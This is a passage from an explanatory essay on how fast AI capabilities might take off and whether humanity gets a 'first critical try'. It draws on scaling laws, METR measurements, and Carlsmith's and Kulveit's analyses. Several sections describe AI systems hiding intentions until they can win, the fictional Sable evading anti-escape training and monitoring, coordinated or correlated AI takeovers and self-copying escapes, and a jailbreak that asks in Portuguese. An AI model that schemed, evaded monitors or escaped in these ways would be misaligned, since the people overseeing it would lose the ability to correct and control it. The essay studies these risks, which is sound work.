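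Christiano had warned that the forecast would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated proofs. That warning is hard to reconcile with moving from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff. If he was correct, and the decisive AI will come from a crowded field, the smaller update seems right.

### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

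Much of the confidence in continuity comes from experience with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured their "loss", which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, more data and larger models. For computing power, the curve was roughly

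L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%, over a range of many powers of ten. Such a curve lets a developer estimate how well the next model will predict text before paying to train it.

A developer can't tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, came in several sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right. The largest, with 175 billion, got 80% right, although the loss had improved quite smoothly between them. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, so an ability can appear without visibly changing the loss curve.

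Gradual improvement can also look like a leap when a task is all-or-nothing. Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability on each step of a task can go from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported leaps in ability have this cause, and that they shrink or vanish when researchers give partial credit. That supports Christiano, since somebody who measures the individual steps could see the ability coming. But partial success doesn't always count outside of tests, as with a proof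 that has one gap or a program that almost manages to break into a bank's computers.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about deception in 2021. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it, but it might act once it is confident of hiding everything. Its behaviour could therefore change overnight even if its ability to hide things grew smoothly. He also suggested that a decisive new method might not greatly improve results on the tasks researchers already measure, but might improve much faster than older methods on tasks that few people were testing. Researchers could not foresee either change from a graph of loss.

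### The sharp left turn

Several MIRI researchers still expected a discontinuity after the success of scaling. Item 15 of Yudkowsky's AGI Ruin predicts that fast capability gains may defeat many alignment methods at once, and uses contraception as an example. Natural selection shaped humans to have descendants, and the desires it gave us served that end well enough for most of our history. Then people developed a great deal of technology, very quickly by evolutionary standards, and used some of it to have sex without having children. Human desires had never fully matched evolution's "goal", but the mismatch mattered little until people had the technology to act on it.

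Soares developed the idea in a 2022 essay, *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, and called it the "sharp left turn". He guessed that some AI would begin to apply its abilities far outside its training, much as humans went to the moon with brains that hadn't evolved for rocketry. It might master physics, biology and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. As its capabilities suddenly increased, its alignment would prove shallow and fail to carry over to the new situations.

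Capabilities might generalise further than alignment because an AI gets more corrective feedback on false beliefs than on wrong goals. If it has false beliefs about engineering, its machines break, and it can learn from that whatever it wants to achieve. Having the wrong goals doesn't make its machines fail. Only its developers would want to correct those goals, and they can do so only if they notice the problem and still have control.

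The comparison with evolution has the same weakness that Christiano pointed out in the chimpanzee example. Natural selection could not examine people's motives or foresee contraception, and it works too slowly to respond within a few centuries. AI developers can test a system for bad motives and retrain it before they build the next, provided the gap between the two systems isn't too large. Soares's argument is therefore strongest if generalisation arrives in a large step. If the imbalance between capability and alignment instead built up gradually, which is also possible, the turn would be less sharp and developers would have more chances to notice it, though they might not know any better how to respond.

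### How many researchers expect continuity?

It is hard to show that opinion has shifted as far as people in the field often assume. The large surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when AI will match humans and how fast technology will improve afterwards. No widely cited survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included a direct question about whether progress will come in small steps or large jumps. The evidence is mainly what prominent individuals write, and most of them belong to a small community whose members have been arguing with each other since 2008.

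*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a company whose AIs help to build their successors and reach superintelligence within a year of matching the best human programmers. This is extremely fast, but each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. In the discussions around the 2021 exchange, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70%, or about 85% if it was defined by Christiano's economic test. The scenario doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind, because such a fast takeoff would still count as hard under that test. Some of the apparent shift towards continuity may just be a change in what people call a hard takeoff.

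AI's uneven abilities have also made it harder to apply the picture that seemed natural in 2008, of an AI that is below human level one month and above it the next. Language models became better than most people at some tasks while remaining worse at others, so AI did not reach human level at a single moment, and there is no agreed date from which to time the takeoff. People who have used each new model for several years have watched AI improve in stages, and they understandably expect this to continue. But world output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one. By Christiano's measure, the takeoff he predicted has hardly begun, and the gradual progress so far is mostly evidence about the approach to it.

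## How fast could a continuous takeoff be?

Continuity limits how much better each AI system is than the last, but not how soon the next one arrives. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who argued for small steps, predicted in a podcast interview that progress would be very rapid very soon and that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

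The pace depends on how much AI contributes to AI research, and on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### When research speeds itself up

A simple model shows what it would take for AI progress to accelerate. Let R be the total amount of AI research anyone has done so far, and S the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. The number r measures how well research pays off:

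S = R^r

If r is 1.2, doubling R makes the software about 2.3 times better. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast:

dR/dt = S

Each doubling of R takes twice as much new research as the one before, but AI does that research 2^r times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. If r is 1.2, this comes to 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Doubling times shrink if r is above 1, stay constant if r is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, and lengthen if r is below 1. This is the same threshold as k = 1 in Yudkowsky's 2013 equation.

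The table assumes that the first doubling of R takes one year.

| r | Each doubling of research takes | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 31 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 5.3 years |
| 2 | Half as long as the last | 1.9 years |

None of these curves contains a jump. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. If it takes a month instead of a year, all the times in the last column shrink by a factor of twelve, and software becomes 1,000 times better in less than three years even if r is only 0.8. So a takeoff could be fast without accelerating, as long as AI does a great deal of research from the moment it takes over the work.

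To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, which means that S triples every year. If R grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. If R only doubled each year, r would be 1.6, and if it quadrupled, r would be 0.8. Nobody has a good measure of R, which has to combine the number of researchers, their skill and the computing power they use for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last, and at the top, about a sixth as long.

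### Do experiments need more chips?

The usual objection to this model is that better software doesn't produce more chips, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so doubling the labour alone makes research only √2 times as fast. If the supply of chips is fixed, dR/dt becomes S^½, and growth accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling now takes 32% longer than the last, so growth slows.

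In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If software twice as good also lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double and the dividing line moves back to r = 1. They also respond to the worry that training a new model takes months, arguing that more efficient training could take less and less time.

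Their reply is convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models. It is less convincing if the benefits of some of the best algorithms appear only in very large training runs, because smaller experiments would miss them. Davidson himself still considers this a real possibility.

### Three forecasts

Davidson's first model, from 2023, centred on computing power. Its main inputs were the amount of training an AI would need to do every cognitive task, how much less it would need to do the first 20% of them, and how fast spending, chips and algorithms would improve. As AI took over more tasks, it would speed up research on chips and software. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one. His weakest assumption was the size of the training gap. He guessed that an AI would need about 10,000 times as much training to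 do every task as to do the first 20%. If the amount of training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, a gap of 10,000 takes four years to cross and a gap of 100 takes two. He couldn't measure the gap directly because neither the AI that could do 20% of tasks nor the one that could do them all existed yet.

In 2025, researchers at Forethought examined software improvements alone. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, described these improvements as one of three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. Davidson and Houlden then modelled what would happen once AI could fully automate AI research. Besides r, their inputs are the initial speed-up in software progress, the distance between current software and the best possible, and how quickly extra researchers working in parallel become less useful.

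Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes gains from added computing power. Any growth in computing power during the explosion would add further progress.

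Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a millionfold improvement in software might mean. A company might start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It could end up with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden call their own model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The weakest input is probably r, since their range for it allows both an explosion and a slowdown.

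*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, set its year-long takeoff in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. One milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had concluded that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, he had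 also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one. At his new doubling time, the shorter task length alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) agreed that this was their model's weakest point. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They came to prefer a forecast that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. That avoids choosing a task length, but it depends on good measurements of the speed-up, which are hard to get.

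### Time horizons

The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and calls this measure the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

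METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If growth continued at that rate, they would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in another 22 months.

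In May, METR had warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it needed harder ones to get this far. The older tasks all have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work. The times also reflect people who are new to a project, so a 27-hour task might take much less time for an employee who already knows the project.

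Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for takeoff because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and developers can't easily train a model to choose well when nobody can quickly tell whether it has.

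The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with OpenAI and Google data on the companies' internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a constant factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the estimates implied. If that continues, the METR trend overstates how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is now, but five months is a short time to judge from.

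### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Time horizons show what a model can do, but a capable model might still do little to speed up a company's work on its next one. METR tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but omits most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

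Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

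The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

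Publicly released models show less sign of this acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the more recent acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so outsiders can't easily confirm it. A point on the index also has no fixed meaning, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale.

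METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The measured feedback loop therefore still depends on human researchers and is weaker than the one in the r model, where AI does all the research.

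Even so, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to supply half of it and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight, so tripling the rate takes about nine times as much labour. Under other plausible assumptions, the multiple could be as low as four. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra's rough estimate of the multiple needed at present is ten.

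Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate, though people may overrate how much their tools help them. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, derived a lower figure from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as it had been from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was of the same quality, AI coding tools alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

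METR's report surprised the AI Futures Project more than anything else that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of under 4%. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their new dates should be treated with caution because they could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong. They also largely accepted METR's estimate, and a 1.3-fold acceleration would have been much less surprising.

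*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws a more limited conclusion. Davidson separates the question of when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He now expects full automation much sooner, but is only moderately more confident of an intelligence explosion. Research sped up even though growth in computing power did not, which counts against economists who think a shortage of chips would cancel almost any gain from extra labour. Chips could still become the bottleneck later, as AI labour becomes more plentiful. Davidson thinks sustained acceleration "still could go either way", but says full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without it.

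### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models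 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement alongside METR's. It is still informative, because Anthropic can see the data it removed from METR's report, and because the policy lets the company act before the acceleration has fully happened.

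### Could automated research miss superintelligence?

These models and measurements all concern AI research, but a superintelligence would have to outperform people at other things too. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI could take over AI research completely without soon becoming superintelligent at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated company's AIs to keep improving their test scores while their abilities outside the laboratory lag far behind.

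Reed starts by observing that AI has become good at what it can practise. The internet contains a vast amount of computer code, and a program that is correct on the page also works when it is run. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help if the relevant examples don't exist.

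He thinks simulated practice wouldn't fill the gap either. Even in programming, AI researchers would struggle to tell whether a simulation was teaching the right skill. On SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. In business or politics, success also depends on what millions of people will choose, and some of that information doesn't exist until they choose. He doubts that AIs could escape the problem by inventing a better way to learn on the job, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which way was better. He therefore expects superintelligence to depend on AI companies gradually deploying their systems throughout the economy.

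METR's results on judgement fit this picture. Reed's argument is also a reason to doubt that r, estimated from progress on well-defined tests, describes progress in general. But the argument is weaker for skills that AI can practise inside a data centre, such as programming, AI research and breaking into computers. An AI that was superhuman at only those could still be dangerous. Practice in the outside world needn't always be slow either, because thousands of copies of a model could work for different customers at once, and developers could train the next version on what they all learned. This would help most in work that gives quick results. It wouldn't shorten a five-year drug trial, so a takeoff that took months in software might take much longer in medicine.

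## Does gradual progress remove the point where failure is final?

A takeoff that lasts years would give people more warnings than one that lasts days, but researchers disagree about whether it would give them more tries. Collier and Harms argued about this in September 2025. Collier held that continuous progress would give humanity more than one try. Yudkowsky had responded to an earlier version of Collier's review by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Collier thought Yudkowsky could be sure of failure only if today's AIs were so unlike superintelligence that studying them would teach people nothing.

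Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that having one shot and having relevant experience are separate matters. If astronomers discovered an asteroid about to hit the Earth, people might have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Their experience with earlier spacecraft would help, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt. Harms likewise counted failures with weaker AIs as attempts at a different and probably easier goal.

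Collier and Harms were partly counting different things. Collier counted chances to work on AIs that resemble the dangerous one, and Harms counted chances to get the dangerous one wrong and survive. Gradual progress can increase the first number without changing the second. Christiano accepts that alignment must work on the first critical try but thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before it, according to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post that collects reviewers' objections to the book.

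Collier answered that the case might be plausible without a break in progress but was not certain. Harms agreed that the book fails to show that doom is certain. He thought it easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, but much harder to predict how good alignment research will be by the time somebody builds one. They still disagreed about whether a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily be able to take over, and about whether the book's takeover story is gradual.

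### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company called Galvanic. One night the engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours. It realises it could gain new skills by changing its own weights, and it finds a way around its training against escaping from the data centre. Its thinking then changes so much that the company's monitoring tools stop working. Within months it can take over the world.

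Clara Collier said in the comments that this story depends on a radical break, because Sable gains a new ability and a new desire to escape overnight. A LessWrong user replied that she had misread it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable's thoughts are "not really" unprecedented, since AI models had thought about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable is the first to find a plan that works, and some AI has to be the first in any story that ends in a takeover. It is better than its predecessors because of three technical advances, one of which lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The user thought three advances of similar size separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, though he expected real progress to be a bit smoother than in the story.

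Collier accepted that the engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers. But Sable later develops another way of thinking that its makers did not expect and cannot read. Another commenter agreed with her that this is a sudden jump in ability that also defeats the monitoring. He added that monitoring could fail without a jump. For example, an overseer with no sense of humour might understand a sincere AI but misunderstand it once it became sarcastic. Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example of safeguards failing to carry over. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around this by asking in Portuguese.

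The sudden change in the story is therefore mostly in what the engineers can see. An alarm either detects a dangerous thought or it doesn't, so a modest change in how an AI thinks can defeat an alarm that worked the day before. Gradual progress could end in a sudden failure, though the story doesn't show that it must, and Collier was right that the result depends on the particular AI and safeguard. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that better monitoring might have led Galvanic to stop the run, but they answer that another company with fewer safeguards would have gone ahead. That answer depends on competition between companies and has little to do with how suddenly AI improves.

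### Crossing a threshold gradually

A simple argument supports Harms. Suppose an AI needs some level of capability, T, to take over the world. If AI starts below T and ends above it, it must reach T at some moment, whether in one jump or a million small steps. People could survive a misaligned AI just before that moment but not just after it. Slower progress delays that moment but doesn't remove it.

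The argument is valid if T is fixed, meaning that the danger level is a property of the AI alone. Collier objected that taking over the world is a "two-place function", which depends on the world as well as on the AI, and she doubted that any particular IQ would be enough. For example, many imagined takeovers involve engineered organisms, and the biologists she asked thought these would require many slow experiments, however clever the designer was. She expected a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond, including with the help of other AIs.

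If Collier is right, T can rise as people improve their defences and institutions, and fall as they neglect them. In the table, AI starts with a capability of 10 and a takeover initially requires 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure either quantity.

| Yearly change in AI capability | Yearly change in the level needed | Years until AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| +50% | None | 5.7 |
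| +50% | +20% | 10.3 |
| +50% | +50% | Never |
| None | −10% | 22 |

In the third row, defences improve as fast as AI does, so there is no first critical try however capable AI becomes. But they would have to keep up for as long as people went on improving AI, and a temporary lapse might be enough for a takeover. In the fourth row, the level of capability needed for a takeover falls. This could happen if people put AI in charge of armies, power grids and factories, or forgot how to run them without it. An AI that was harmless at release could then become able to take over without improving. A slow takeoff gives people more time to become dependent on AI as well as more time to build defences.

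Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that there may also be no single moment when AI becomes able to take over, because any attempt succeeds with some probability. Suppose five misaligned generations of AI each attempt a takeover, with chances of success of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and well over half of that risk comes from the first four. Nobody could say which generation was the critical one, but people still could not recover from a successful takeover by any of them.

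Real AIs might not behave like this. People who caught the first generation trying would probably change course, and an AI that understood its poor odds might wait, in which case gradual progress could look safe until very late. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that if AIs hid their intentions until they could win, their behaviour would change suddenly without any leap in ability. A commenter later made the same argument under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*.

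Another commenter objected that this kind of scheming is an assumption, and that engineers make cars safer bit by bit without ever "solving" car safety. Someone replied with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold had stopped the seals in a booster from holding back hot gas. Engineers can improve seals step by step, but on a given launch a seal either holds or fails. The objector also argued, more convincingly, that a prediction of near-certain doom needs several assumptions to hold at once. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. This is a good reason to doubt near-certainty, but the risk could still be high enough to worry about.

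### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith, too, thinks we can infer little about the odds of failure from having only one try. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from their mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but people drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. He leaves open how likely failure is with AI. He thinks people would first have to rely on AIs' motives for their safety when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he divides into four kinds.

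An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. The classic example is a self-improving AI that has become far more capable than all its rivals. Carlsmith counts AIs as one agent if they share a history and want the same things for the world, so a million copies of one model could be a single agent. He thinks people could and should try to prevent this kind of advantage by spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that no single AI could defeat everyone else. This would be hard if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly.

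Several AIs have a coordination advantage if they are able to cooperate and could take over by doing so. For example, one company's AI might protect the banks from hackers, while another's supervises AI workers and a third's commands an army's drones. None of them could take over alone, but together they control much of what people would use to resist. Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is harder to prevent, because people may need other powerful AIs to hold any one powerful AI in check. If development continues, he thinks some set of AIs will probably have this advantage eventually. People could delay it by relying more on human work, on AI that does not pursue goals of its own, and on tools whose behaviour they can verify. They could also prevent AIs from communicating privately, but he doubts that this would work for long against highly superintelligent ones.

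AIs have a short-term correlation advantage if enough of them seeking power at about the same time would disempower humanity, even without a shared plan. A war might give many AIs the same opportunity at once. One AI might also rebel openly and lead others to join, either to share the gains or because they expected their own chances to get worse if the rebellion failed. Carlsmith thinks this kind of correlated power-seeking is even harder to prevent, because stopping AIs from communicating would not be enough.

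With a long-term correlation advantage, separate grabs for power by AIs could add up over a longer period. An AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across data centres in one country, and six months later another AI might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. Carlsmith thinks this is easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because people would have time to deal with the first escape before the second. If they failed, the AIs' gains could add up without the AIs acting at about the same time.

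Carlsmith treats the unilateral advantage as a special case of the coordination advantage, in which the set of AIs contains only one. Keeping every AI too weak to take over alone therefore removes one kind of critical try but may leave another. It can still make disaster less likely, because more AIs would have to go wrong. If a takeover needed three AIs and each independently had a 20% chance of being willing to join, all three would be willing less than 1% of the time. If their developers had all used the same flawed training method, the AIs could share the same faults, and the figure could be close to 20%.

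### Is there ever one system to align?

The most serious objection to the idea of a first critical try came from a commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, who denied that there would ever be an "it" to align. He expected AIs to take over more and more of the world's decisions, without any single release mattering very much. Developers would notice the faults in each version and correct them in the next, as they had already done with Sydney, the hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023.

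He compared AI to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would gradually become healthier and cleverer than everybody else, get the best jobs, and own more of the world's wealth, but nobody would ever create "the superhuman" who then seized power.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a single AI must be perfect on the day it is turned on. But the commenter granted that the engineered people would at some point be able to seize power together, though he expected them to gain power through ordinary business and politics first. In Carlsmith's terms, they would then have a coordination advantage, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill from then on. The same could happen with a large population of AIs that no developer had designed as a whole.

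One reply was that a try is critical when people could no longer contain a failure, and that the commenter was in effect predicting that they always could. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AIs will take more and more control. Microsoft could fix Sydney because it could change or withdraw the chatbot. If AIs ran the companies, the courts and the army, people would have to act through those same AIs to correct them. His argument is therefore strongest for the early stages, and it holds later only if AIs are well aligned by the time people can no longer overrule them.

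Another reply was that the point of no return may come long before any visible takeover, without a clear sign that it has passed. As an example, the commenter pointed to people in the same discussion who had argued that a ban would damage the economy because AI accounted for so much of the stock market. One of them put AI's share at more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The commenter thought that little of the market's value had depended on AI five years earlier. If each year of progress makes stopping more expensive, people might eventually be unwilling to stop even after they recognised the danger.

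A decision that is expensive to reverse is still reversible, though. Another participant in the discussion thought a ban would probably cost less than the Second World War, which countries fought when they thought it necessary. When reversal is expensive, the point of no return depends on how frightened people are as well as on what AI can do. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay wanted the definition of a critical try to depend on whether people were unlikely to stop a process once it had started, because they either could not or would not.

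### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control permanently without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI replaces human work and thought, that need disappears, and these systems may drift away from what people want, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked.

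Firms need people both to do the work and to buy the products. About 60% of America's national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of its output. If AI does most of the work, most people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want. Firms that insist on human oversight may also lose business to firms that don't.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue, which can give its citizens less attention. Rulers have to consider that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might remove that risk. Similarly, ideas that badly damage the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. This limit would weaken if AIs could create ideas and spread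 them among themselves.

Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They might not notice how much influence they had lost, because they could be richer and safer than before and still have elections. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI companies can use the same resources more profitably.

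*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the first condition tends to lead to the second. Strikes, protests and refusing to obey orders work because those in power need people's cooperation. A general strike would be a powerful threat while AI did half the work, but not once it did nearly all of it.

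This process may have no critical try. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the accumulated effect of many local decisions to hand tasks over, often for good reasons. The combined effect might be irreversible even if each handover could be undone. MIRI's argument about tries therefore doesn't cover the whole danger. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss, so people could still lose their influence even if a developer passed every critical try.

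Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios like this one are unlikely to unfold as described. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People organise, form rival political movements and fight over new technology. They also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects AI's path to branch or reverse, and thinks that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval before anybody builds it.

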